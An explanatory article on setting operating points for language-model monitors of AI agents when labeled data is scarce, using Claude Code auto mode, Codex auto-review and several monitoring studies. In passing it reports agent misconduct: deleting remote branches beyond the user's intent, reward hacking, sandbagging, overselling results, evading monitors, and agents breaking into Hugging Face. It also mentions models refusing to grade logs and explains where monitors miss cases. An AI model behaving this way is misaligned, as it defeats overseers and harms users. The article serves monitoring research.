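# Choosing Operating Points for Language Model Monitors Without Labeled Ground Truth

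## What a monitor's operating point is and why labels are missing

A prompted monitor is a language model instructed in ordinary words to judge whether a text, an action or a transcript shows a specified kind of harm or misbehavior. Companies use prompted monitors to screen what people write to chatbots and to supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, for instance, addresses developers who want a model to moderate content under a written policy.

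A monitor can miss harmful items and flag harmless ones. Its operating point is the pair of rates at which it makes these two errors. Someone has to choose that point because most changes that make a monitor flag more readily reduce misses but add false alarms. The standard way to choose requires items that people have already correctly labeled as harmful or harmless. For rare misbehavior, there are usually very few labeled items or their labels are doubtful, and sometimes there are none.

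### A monitor that reads an agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a language model, called the monitor, answers in the user's place. Auto mode has been the default on several subscription plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. Operations that cannot do much damage, such as reading a file, skip the check. A shell command or a web request goes to the monitor, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to block the latest one. The monitor first answers only yes or no. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons at length before giving a final verdict. In one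 incident behind the design, a user asked for a cleanup of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) and the agent moved to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. In an early version, introduced in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer rated the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100, and the program allowed the action only if the score was below 80. The 80 is a cutoff, the score at or above which a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI's current documentation, *Auto-review*, instead describes a decision with a written rationale.

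An action is a positive case if it actually contains what the monitor looks for, and a benign case otherwise. A label is a trusted judgment about whether an action is a positive or a benign case.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical monitor scores 10,000 actions from 0 to 100, and 100 of the actions are positive. The base rate, the share of items that are positive, is therefore 1%. The table gives the results at three cutoffs.

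| Cutoff | Positives flagged (of 100) | Benign flagged (of 9,900) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 67% |
| 80 | 70 | 99 | 70% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 41% |
| 60 | 90 | 495 | 90% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 15% |

At a cutoff of 80, the monitor flags 70 of the 100 positives, so its recall is 70% and its miss rate is 30%. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 benign actions, so its false-alarm rate, often called the false positive rate, is 1%. In total, it raises 169 alerts on 10,000 actions, a flag rate of 1.69%. Since 70 of those alerts are real, precision is 41%, and precision would be lower if positives were rarer.

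Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 60 catches 20 more positives but adds 396 false alarms. Raising it from 80 to 95 removes 79 false alarms but misses 30 more positives. Workload alone can determine the choice of cutoff. A team with an alert budget of 200, meaning it has time to examine 200 alerts, could handle the 169 alerts at a cutoff of 80 but not the 585 at 60.

Only one of these rates is visible without labels, and that is the flag rate. Writing b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate:

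flag rate = b × R + (1 − b) × F

At the middle cutoff, the flag rate is 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0169, or 1.69%. Observing only this rate gives one equation with three unknowns (the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate). The rate would be the same if there were no positives and the monitor flagged 1.69% of benign actions, or if 1.69% of actions were positive and the monitor made no errors.

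Real monitors with equal flag rates differ this much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of finding false successes, where an agent reports a task as done when it is not. When each method flagged the 10% of transcripts it scored as most suspicious, a small classifier trained on word statistics found 72% of the false successes and the best language model judge found 13%. At a 5% flag rate, the figures were 51% and 6%. Measuring these differences required labels.

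### What else moves the operating point

A monitor that answers yes or no has no cutoff to adjust, so its owner has to change other things. These also affect monitors that give scores.

The wording of the instruction is the most direct of them. In auto mode, the quick first check and the slower second check use the same prompt except for the final instruction, which tells the model to "err on the side of blocking" in the first check and to reason carefully in the second. Wording can also change how the monitor treats one class of action without affecting the rest, which a cutoff cannot do. The prompt in *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* tells the reviewer not to assign high risk just because a file is outside the project's folders, and to be more cautious when part of the transcript is missing. OpenAI now lets companies and individual users rewrite parts of the policy, so a single product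 may run at many operating points. A later section covers how much alert rates shift when the wording changes.

Changing the model behind a monitor can also change its operating point, even if the cutoff stays the same. The early Codex reviewer used GPT-5.4 where it was available and otherwise used whatever model the user's session was running, with a cutoff of 80 in both cases. A score of 80 from one model may not mean the same thing as an 80 from another. A better model can also lower both error rates at once, whereas moving the cutoff lowers one and raises the other. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

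The number of operating points depends on the monitor's answer format. A yes-or-no answer gives one, while a score from 0 to 100 gives one for each distinct score the monitor actually uses, which may be far fewer than 101. If a monitor rates nearly everything 10, 20 or 85, for example, cutoffs of 30 and 80 have practically the same effect. How the system handles failed answers also matters. The early Codex reviewer's program treated a timeout, a crash or a garbled reply as a risk of 100, so no cutoff up to 100 would remove those refusals.

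The monitor's input has a similar effect. Anthropic tested a version that received the agent's commands without the user's messages. That version had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Anthropic later strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Monitors also differ in the unit they judge. Auto mode treats a chain of commands as one action, while other monitors judge a whole session. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of benign actions, the rate Anthropic measured for the complete check. If false alarms were independent, a session of 100 benign actions would have a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.996^100). Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but the per-action and per-session rates would still be very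 different. Even with the unit fixed, a rate can mislead if the reader doesn't know its denominator. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 agent actions were sent to review because they went outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer denied 7, a flag rate of about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions.

Finally, adding a second stage changes both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Auto mode is a staged monitor, in which a fast, sensitive check passes only suspicious items to a slower, stricter one. On Anthropic's test sets, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of recorded dangerous ones. With the second check added, the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The monitor blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so the second check can remove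 both correct and false alerts but can't catch anything the first missed.

### How tuning works when labels exist

The standard tool is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) traces the idea to signal detection theory, the study of telling a signal from noise. To draw the curve, one takes a labeled set and computes, for each cutoff, the share of positives and the share of benign items that score at or above it. Each cutoff gives one point, so the three rows of the table above are three points on one curve.

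To pick among them, one needs the base rate and the costs of the two errors. Say a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Counted in false alarms, the errors in the table then cost 620 at a cutoff of 95 (60 misses and 20 false alarms), 399 at 80 and 595 at 60, so 80 is the best of the three. If a miss costs a hundred times as much, 60 wins. If the two errors cost the same, 95 does. On the graph, the best point is where the curve touches a straight line of slope

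((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

with the line pushed as far toward the upper left as it will go. At that point any further gain in recall would cost more in false alarms than it is worth.

All of this runs on the two columns of counts in the table. Without labels nobody has those columns.

### Why the labels are missing

Positives may be too rare to collect in large numbers. Anthropic had 52 real dangerous actions to test on, because each one requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. A tuning procedure can still return a cutoff from 52 cases, but the recall estimates are so uncertain that the cutoff may mostly reflect which cases turned up. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's internal traffic also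 contained too few of the possible dangerous scenarios, and they measured recall on synthetic ones.

In other cases, the traffic may contain positives that nobody has found, because reviewers read only the alerts. In the example above, labeling the 169 alerts at a cutoff of 80 would be enough to calculate precision but not recall, because the 30 misses are among the 9,831 unflagged actions. Someone who read 300 of those at random would expect to find about one miss. A user's past approval is not a good substitute for a label either. In an Anthropic test, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command.

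Experts can also disagree about the same item. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic counts that as no consent, but another reviewer might reasonably say the request covered it. Trębacz and colleagues report 99.3% recall on three categories of attack by planted instructions, and 90.2% once they included categories such as destructive deletion. The monitor had let most of the additional missed cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. Relabeling those cases would raise the measured recall without any change to the monitor. When labelers disagree like this, each one's labels give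 a different ROC curve, and collecting more labels does not produce a single curve to tune on.

Harms are hardest to label when they depend on an intention the transcript may not show. An agent that writes a faulty test may have made a mistake or may be sabotaging the project, and the text can be identical either way. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could produce a request that looks benign. Labelers might then agree with one another and all be wrong, so the curve would look sound but measure something other than the intended harm. Anthropic largely avoids the problem by blocking the dangerous action whether it comes from overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions or a misaligned model. A monitor meant to find deception or deliberate sabotage can't do this, because it has to judge intent.

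### Five ways to choose anyway

Each of the following approaches puts some quantity that it treats as known in the place of the missing labels.

- Setting the cutoff from presumed-benign traffic, ordinary use that people treat as free of positives without having checked all of it, takes the false-alarm rate as known, because every alert on such traffic counts as false.
- Setting the cutoff from recorded positives (misbehavior captured in real use) and constructed positives (cases that people write, prompt or simulate for testing) takes as known the recall on those cases and assumes that it carries over to the real ones.
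- Setting the cutoff from the costs of errors takes as known how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and relies on a calibrated score, one for which about 10% of the items scored 0.1 are positive.
- Labeling a small random sample takes as known each item's chance of entering the sample, and uses the reviewers' labels to estimate how many positives the monitor missed.
- Comparing the verdicts of several monitors on the same items takes as known how their errors are related, most simply that they err independently, and works back from the pattern of disagreement to each monitor's accuracy.

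## How rare misbehavior limits what an alert is worth

Whatever the cutoff, either a person reads the alerts or a program acts on them. How useful the alerts are depends on precision, the share of alerts that flag actual misbehavior. A monitor with low error rates can still have very poor precision when misbehavior is rare, because wrongly flagging even a small percentage of a huge number of benign items produces many false alarms.

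### Deriving precision from the error rates

As before, b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate. Among N items, the monitor flags b × R × N positives and (1 − b) × F × N benign items, so

precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is that the monitor flagged the item. The rule is often easier to use with odds:

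odds that a flagged item is positive = b / (1 − b) × R / F

The monitor is R / F times as likely to flag a positive item as a benign one. With 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, this ratio is 18, whatever the base rate. In a test set that is half positive, the odds that an item is positive start at 1 to 1, and an alert raises them to 18 to 1, a precision of 95%. If only 1 item in 1,000 is positive, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same alert raises them to about 1 to 56.

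The table shows this for 100,000 items at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. In every row, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 positives.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms (of 99,900 benign) | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 5,085 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 0.4% | 400 | 490 | 18% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 90% |

Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode's complete check. Even at that rate, about four alerts in five would be false at this base rate. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly the base rate times recall, which is 0.09% here.

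Better recall hardly improves precision. In the top row, catching all 100 positives would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it, to 3.5%. Labeling mistakes also matter when positives are this rare. If labelers wrongly marked just 0.1% of the benign items as positive, the labeled positives would include about as many mistakes as real cases.

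### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson made the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a modest site that generates 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of system activity) a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would affect 20 records in total, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

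Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 1 benign record in 100,000, or about 10 a day. If it also caught all 20 positive records, 66% of its alarms would be real. At a more plausible recall of 70%, 58% would be real. A seemingly excellent false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and worried that operators would learn to ignore one that was usually wrong.

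The argument also applies to prompted monitors, but the problem is less severe when the unit is a whole incident rather than a single record or step. Someone defending a network can catch an intrusion without flagging every record of it. If each record had an independent 30% chance of raising an alarm, an intrusion with ten records would have a 97% chance of raising at least one (1 − 0.7^10). A much stricter cutoff might therefore miss few additional intrusions. Similarly, a monitor has several chances to catch an agent that misbehaves over many steps. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a monitor that misreads what the user authorized at one step will probably misread it at the next.

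### Correcting a benchmark's precision

Researchers often test monitors on sets in which about half the items are positive, which makes precision look far better than it would be in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) corrects for this. It has 1,000 short action histories in pairs, with one ethical and one unethical history for the same task. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether one will follow.

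The correction keeps the two error rates from the balanced benchmark and recalculates precision as if 8% of the histories were unethical. The paper gives an example with 100 user queries, 8 of them malicious, and a detector that classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The detector flags about 7 of the malicious queries and about 9 of the 92 benign ones, so only 44% of its alerts are correct.

In the table below, the recall and the precision at 8% come from *PreAct-Bench*. The other two columns follow from the formula above and are approximate.

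| Model | Recall | Precision at an 8% base rate | Implied false-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 35% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 68% | 45% | 7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 73% | 89% | 0.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 90% | 0.4% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 had 69% recall and 100% precision, with no false alarms on about 500 ethical histories. But that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%, which would bring precision down to about 10% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

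The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of the unethical histories and had a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. No model met both criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came closest, missing 27%. Letting a model reason before answering shifted its operating point. For the smaller Qwen model, reasoning raised precision from 45% to 83% but also raised the miss rate from 32% to 45%. For the larger one, reasoning raised the miss rate from 27% to 52% and barely changed precision.

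The 8% figure may be far too high. It is the share of chatbot queries that are malicious, which the researchers used as the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. The correction also changes only the proportion of benign items, not the items themselves. GPT-5-mini wrote both halves of the benchmark, and each ethical history is paired with an unethical one for the same task. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to recognize as benign, in which case the benchmark overstates the false-alarm rate.

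### The auditors that caught 98% of reward hacking

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news story that circulated in November 2026, reported that AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking (cheating on the way a task is scored) in agents' logs. The story also reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), published in October, reused agent transcripts that people had labeled for METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems. In METR's tests, the best monitors had caught 80% to 90% of the misbehavior at a 5% false-alarm rate. Hall and Thompson kept the prompt close to the original and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and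 around 80% of the sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to grade the logs.

What base rate produces 3,000 false alarms per 2,000 catches? The ratio of false alarms to catches is

((1 − b) × F) / (b × R)

and here it equals 1.5. If the false-alarm rate was 5% and recall 98%, the base rate works out at about 3.3%. But a 2% base rate with a 3% false-alarm rate gives exactly the same ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't settle the matter. Either way the assumed misbehavior is fairly common. If only 1 transcript in 1,000 contained reward hacking, the same auditor, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches. The 3,000 is a fact about one assumed mix of traffic, and a company with better-behaved agents would see a much worse ratio from an equally good auditor.

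The 98% may not hold in other settings either. METR cautioned that its collection has few natural examples of misbehavior and that they lack diversity. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's transcript and the recorded outcome, and asked whether the agent had hacked its reward. On a small sample from 26 tasks, the model missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the other runs. Because it flagged honest runs at a higher rate than hacked ones, an alert was, if anything, weak evidence that the run was honest.

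Part of the gap probably comes from what the labels mean. METR suspects that an attempted reward hack will normally show up in what the agent writes, for example in its code. The labels in *BenchShield* also depended on whether the attempt affected the score, and determining that can require the grader's source code and records, which the model didn't have. A monitor will do better against labels that people made from the same text it reads. Labeling attempts isn't wrong, but someone who cares about successful hacks should expect less than 98%.

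Hall and Thompson thought the auditors they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehavior, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is on average. The claim about estimation is weaker when misbehavior is rare.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

The share of items a monitor flags is not itself an estimate of how common misbehavior is, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978), for medical screening. It starts from the equation for the flag rate in the previous section:

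flag rate = b × R + (1 − b) × F = F + b × (R − F)

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by (R − F) gives

b = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

If the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and it flags 5.9% of items, the estimated base rate is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 1%.

When misbehavior is rare, this estimate is much more sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate than to errors in recall. If the assumed recall is off by a tenth, the estimate is off by roughly a tenth, which is tolerable. An error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about the same number of percentage points whether the base rate is 20% or 0.1%. In the example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% gives an estimated base rate of 2.2%, and assuming 6% gives a negative number. So the auditors in Hall and Thompson can measure rare misbehavior only if they know their false-alarm rate on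 the traffic in question to within a fraction of the base rate. The correction also needs a monitor that flags positives more often than benign items, which the one in *BenchShield* did not.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works. A language model judged each session for overselling success, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better verified than it is, and for monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review or monitoring process without permission. The judge also marked severe cases, in which the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

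In the public sessions, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627.

The next table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the 1.9%. Both the false-alarm rates and the recalls in it are hypothetical.

| False-alarm rate | Estimated base rate if recall is 90% | Estimated base rate if recall is 50% |
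|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 2% | below zero | below zero |

A false-alarm rate of 1% would remove more than half of the corrected estimate in the 90% column. At 2%, the expected false alarms would exceed the number of flagged sessions and the estimate would be negative, which is most naturally read as consistent with no severe evasion. The usual error bars cover only sampling error, which is about 0.4 percentage points either way for 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, so they don't reflect this effect of false alarms.

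The false-alarm rate was probably well below 1%. Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure to avoid false positives among severe cases. They spot-checked the cases flagged in 100 random sessions and revised the instructions. They also had a second model argue that the behavior was absent, and it could overturn the first verdict. The results on Transluce's own sessions also suggest a low rate. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 37 severe flags for monitor evasion there, even if the agents had behaved perfectly, but the reported figure rounds to 0.0%, which means at most one flag.

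That check applies only to Transluce's sessions, and the judge could easily have a higher false-alarm rate on the public ones. For example, a public transcript may leave out a conversation in which the user allowed the agent to skip a review. The two collections may also differ in their models, tasks and users, so the gap between 1.9% and 0.0% could reflect real differences in behavior, differences in how easy the sessions are to judge, or both. Precautions against false alarms can also make the judge miss real misbehavior, which would mean the true rate is above 1.9%.

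A more direct check would be for people to read all the flagged sessions, since 1.9% is only about 95. This would measure the judge's precision on this traffic and, since precision × flag rate = b × R, replace the guess about false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 70 of the 95, for example, at least 1.4% of all sessions would contain severe evasion. Recall would still be unknown, and estimating it would require sampling the sessions that the judge cleared. I expect reviewers would also disagree about which sessions count as severe.

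### What happens to the person reading the alerts

So far we have assumed that the person reading the alerts makes no mistakes. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

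Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer. However, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely vanished when volunteers could correct a hasty answer. Some of the misses may therefore come from a habit of quickly answering "no," which a review tool could counteract with an undo button.

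When a monitor's precision is low, reviewers who read only its alerts see few real cases and are likely to miss a larger share of them. A stricter cutoff can therefore sometimes catch more misbehavior overall. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and about 2% precision, and its reviewers miss 30% of the real cases they see, so that together they catch 63% of all real cases. At a stricter cutoff with 75% recall and 50% precision, reviewers who miss 7% would bring the total to 70%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they would also read 150 alerts per 100,000 items instead of about 5,000. These miss rates come from image searches and may not hold for transcripts, but reviewers of transcripts probably also miss more when real cases are rare.

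The closest evidence for coding agents is the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that the testers had refused.

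The drop from 17% to 5% may well reflect fatigue or habit, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw just one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points, and those who had already handled 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a production database. The test was reported in a product announcement by the company that sells the monitor.

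A larger problem is that the test measured only recall. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not report how often the people or the monitor flagged the testers' ordinary requests by mistake. In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so a careful reader would approve about as many. People also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no when something seems worth their attention. The experiment is decent evidence that people who must review every request stop reading closely. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer who sees only alerts, especially if a fair share of them are real.

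### When a low-precision alert is still worth reading

At 2% precision, a reviewer has to read 50 alerts on average to find one real case. This is worthwhile if finding the case is worth more than the reviewer's time. At five minutes per alert, the review takes a little over four hours, which is reasonable for catching an agent that leaks a company's source code but too long for catching one that exaggerated its test results.

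The precision of the extra alerts matters more than the overall precision when someone is deciding whether to lower a cutoff. In the previous section's example, lowering the cutoff from 80 to 60 added 20 catches and 396 false alarms, so only 4.8% of the added alerts were real, compared with 15% of all alerts at the lower cutoff. At five minutes per alert, each additional catch takes about an hour and three quarters of review.

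The choice of cutoff also depends on the alert budget, which is the number of alerts reviewers have time to read. If reviewers picked 200 alerts at random from the monitor in this section's first table, they would find about 4 real cases at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 37 at 0.4%. If the scores carry any information, reviewers would find more by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, and a loose cutoff would then mostly add alerts that nobody opens.

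Low precision matters less when nobody has to read every alert. To estimate how common a behavior is, a reviewer can read a random sample of the alerts. Alerts can also go to a second monitor, though how much this helps depends on whether the two monitors make different mistakes. If the second monitor also flagged positives 18 times as often as benign items, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, precision in the top row of that table would rise from 1.8% to about 24%. Errors from two prompts to the same model are unlikely to be that independent.

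Choosing what to monitor can help more than any of this. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved. Hall and Thompson recount that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on it. Misbehavior is presumably common in such a set. If 20% of the transcripts contained it, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 82%. On traffic where 1 item in 1,000 contains misbehavior, the same monitor at the same cutoff would have a precision of about 2%.

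## Setting the cutoff from traffic presumed benign

Almost everything a monitor checks is harmless, so a team with a few dozen confirmed positives may have millions of benign items. The simplest way to use them is to run the monitor on ordinary traffic, treat all of it as benign, and choose the cutoff that flags an acceptable share, such as 1%. This requires no examples of misbehavior. In one of its monitoring tests, METR set each monitor's cutoff this way to flag 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only its assigned task.

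Lowering a monitor's cutoff can't reduce recall, because everything it caught before is still flagged. So of all the cutoffs that keep false alarms within a limit, the lowest has the highest recall, and a team can find it without knowing what that recall is.

A cutoff's false-alarm rate also doesn't depend on how common misbehavior is, whereas the cutoff that minimizes total errors does. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two bell-shaped score distributions. When positives became twice as common as benign items, the cutoff with the fewest total errors had a false-alarm rate of 25.7%. The cutoff set for a 5% false-alarm rate didn't change, and its rate stayed at 5%.

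The limit on false alarms often comes from staffing. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set their monitors' cutoffs from benign transcripts alone. They argue that this is realistic for a company because its review capacity determines how many false alarms it can handle. A company with 100,000 items a day and time to review 200 alerts needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% or less.

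### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it where people can't agree on how serious each error is or find it morally unacceptable to weigh one against the other. Their main example limits the worse error, which in cancer diagnosis is telling a sick patient that they are healthy. People who set a monitor's cutoff from benign traffic usually limit false alarms, because those are the errors they can measure, even when a miss would be worse.

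A cutoff that flags 5% of the benign sample will often flag more than 5% of all benign traffic, because the sample may happen to contain unusually low scores. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a cutoff this way in each. Only about half of the cutoffs had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

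Their remedy is to use a higher cutoff and calculate how much higher it has to be. Take n independent benign items that played no part in building the monitor, and sort their scores from lowest to highest. Use the k-th lowest score as the cutoff, and flag only items that score strictly above it, which keeps the result valid when scores tie. If α is the limit on the false-alarm rate, then

probability that the true rate exceeds α ≤ Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

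where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. To see why, picture the ideal cutoff, the one that exactly a share α of all benign items would exceed. The chosen cutoff is too low only if it falls below the ideal one, which requires at least k of the n sampled scores to fall below it too. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the sum is the binomial probability of k or more such scores. The team picks the smallest k for which the sum is no more than δ, the risk it accepts of exceeding the limit.

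The strictest choice is k = n, where the cutoff is the highest benign score in the sample. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, and requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample size:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the minimum number of benign items is 59 for a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 90% recall, half the alerts are real only if the false-alarm rate is about 0.09% (see the previous section). Certifying that rate takes at least 3,328 benign items, which are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but it would be very hard to collect as many positives.

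The minimum sample gives a valid cutoff but not an efficient one. This table shows how many benign items can score above the cutoff with a 1% limit and 95% confidence.

| Benign items in the sample | Items allowed above the cutoff | Share of the sample flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

With 299 items, the true false-alarm rate averages only about 0.33%, a third of what the team was willing to accept, so the monitor misses positives that a looser cutoff would catch. A larger sample recovers most of that loss. METR's 5% cutoff could be one that about six of 120 innocent runs scored above. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, METR could have allowed only one of the 120 to score above the cutoff.

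Another problem is that prompted monitors tend to reuse a few scores. If many benign items share the top score, a cutoff must either flag all of them or flag nothing. Pramod and colleagues call the share of benign items at the top score the saturation floor. One of their monitors gave the maximum score to about a quarter of benign transcripts, so it had no usable cutoff at their 10% limit.

### Conformal risk control for a monitor that scores every step

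So far each item has had one score, but a monitor that watches a model while it works scores every step, and its false alarms add up over a session, like the per-action errors in the first section. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that with an independent 5% false-alarm rate per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over 10 steps and 64% over 20. If the steps aren't independent, the chance over 20 steps can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. A team that sets its cutoff on individual steps therefore doesn't know how often it will interrupt a harmless session.

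*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting the cutoff on whole sequences. At each step, a verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below a cutoff λ. A benign sequence counts as one false alarm no matter how many of its estimates fall below λ, so only its lowest estimate matters.

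To choose λ they use conformal risk control, a method that adds a small correction to the error rate in a sample so that a limit holds for new cases on average. They pick the highest λ for which

n / (n + 1) × (share of safe sequences flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe sequences and ε is the limit. This is the same as counting one extra false alarm in one extra sequence. With 1,000 safe sequences and a 1% limit, it allows 9 false alarms, compared with 4 under the rule of Tong, Feng and Li. It also needs only 99 sequences for a 1% limit, instead of 299.

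Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit only on average over the samples a team might have drawn, so a cutoff set from one sample can produce a rate above the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen confidence, as the Neyman-Pearson rule does. A team that sets its cutoff once and runs it for months has more reason to use the stricter version.

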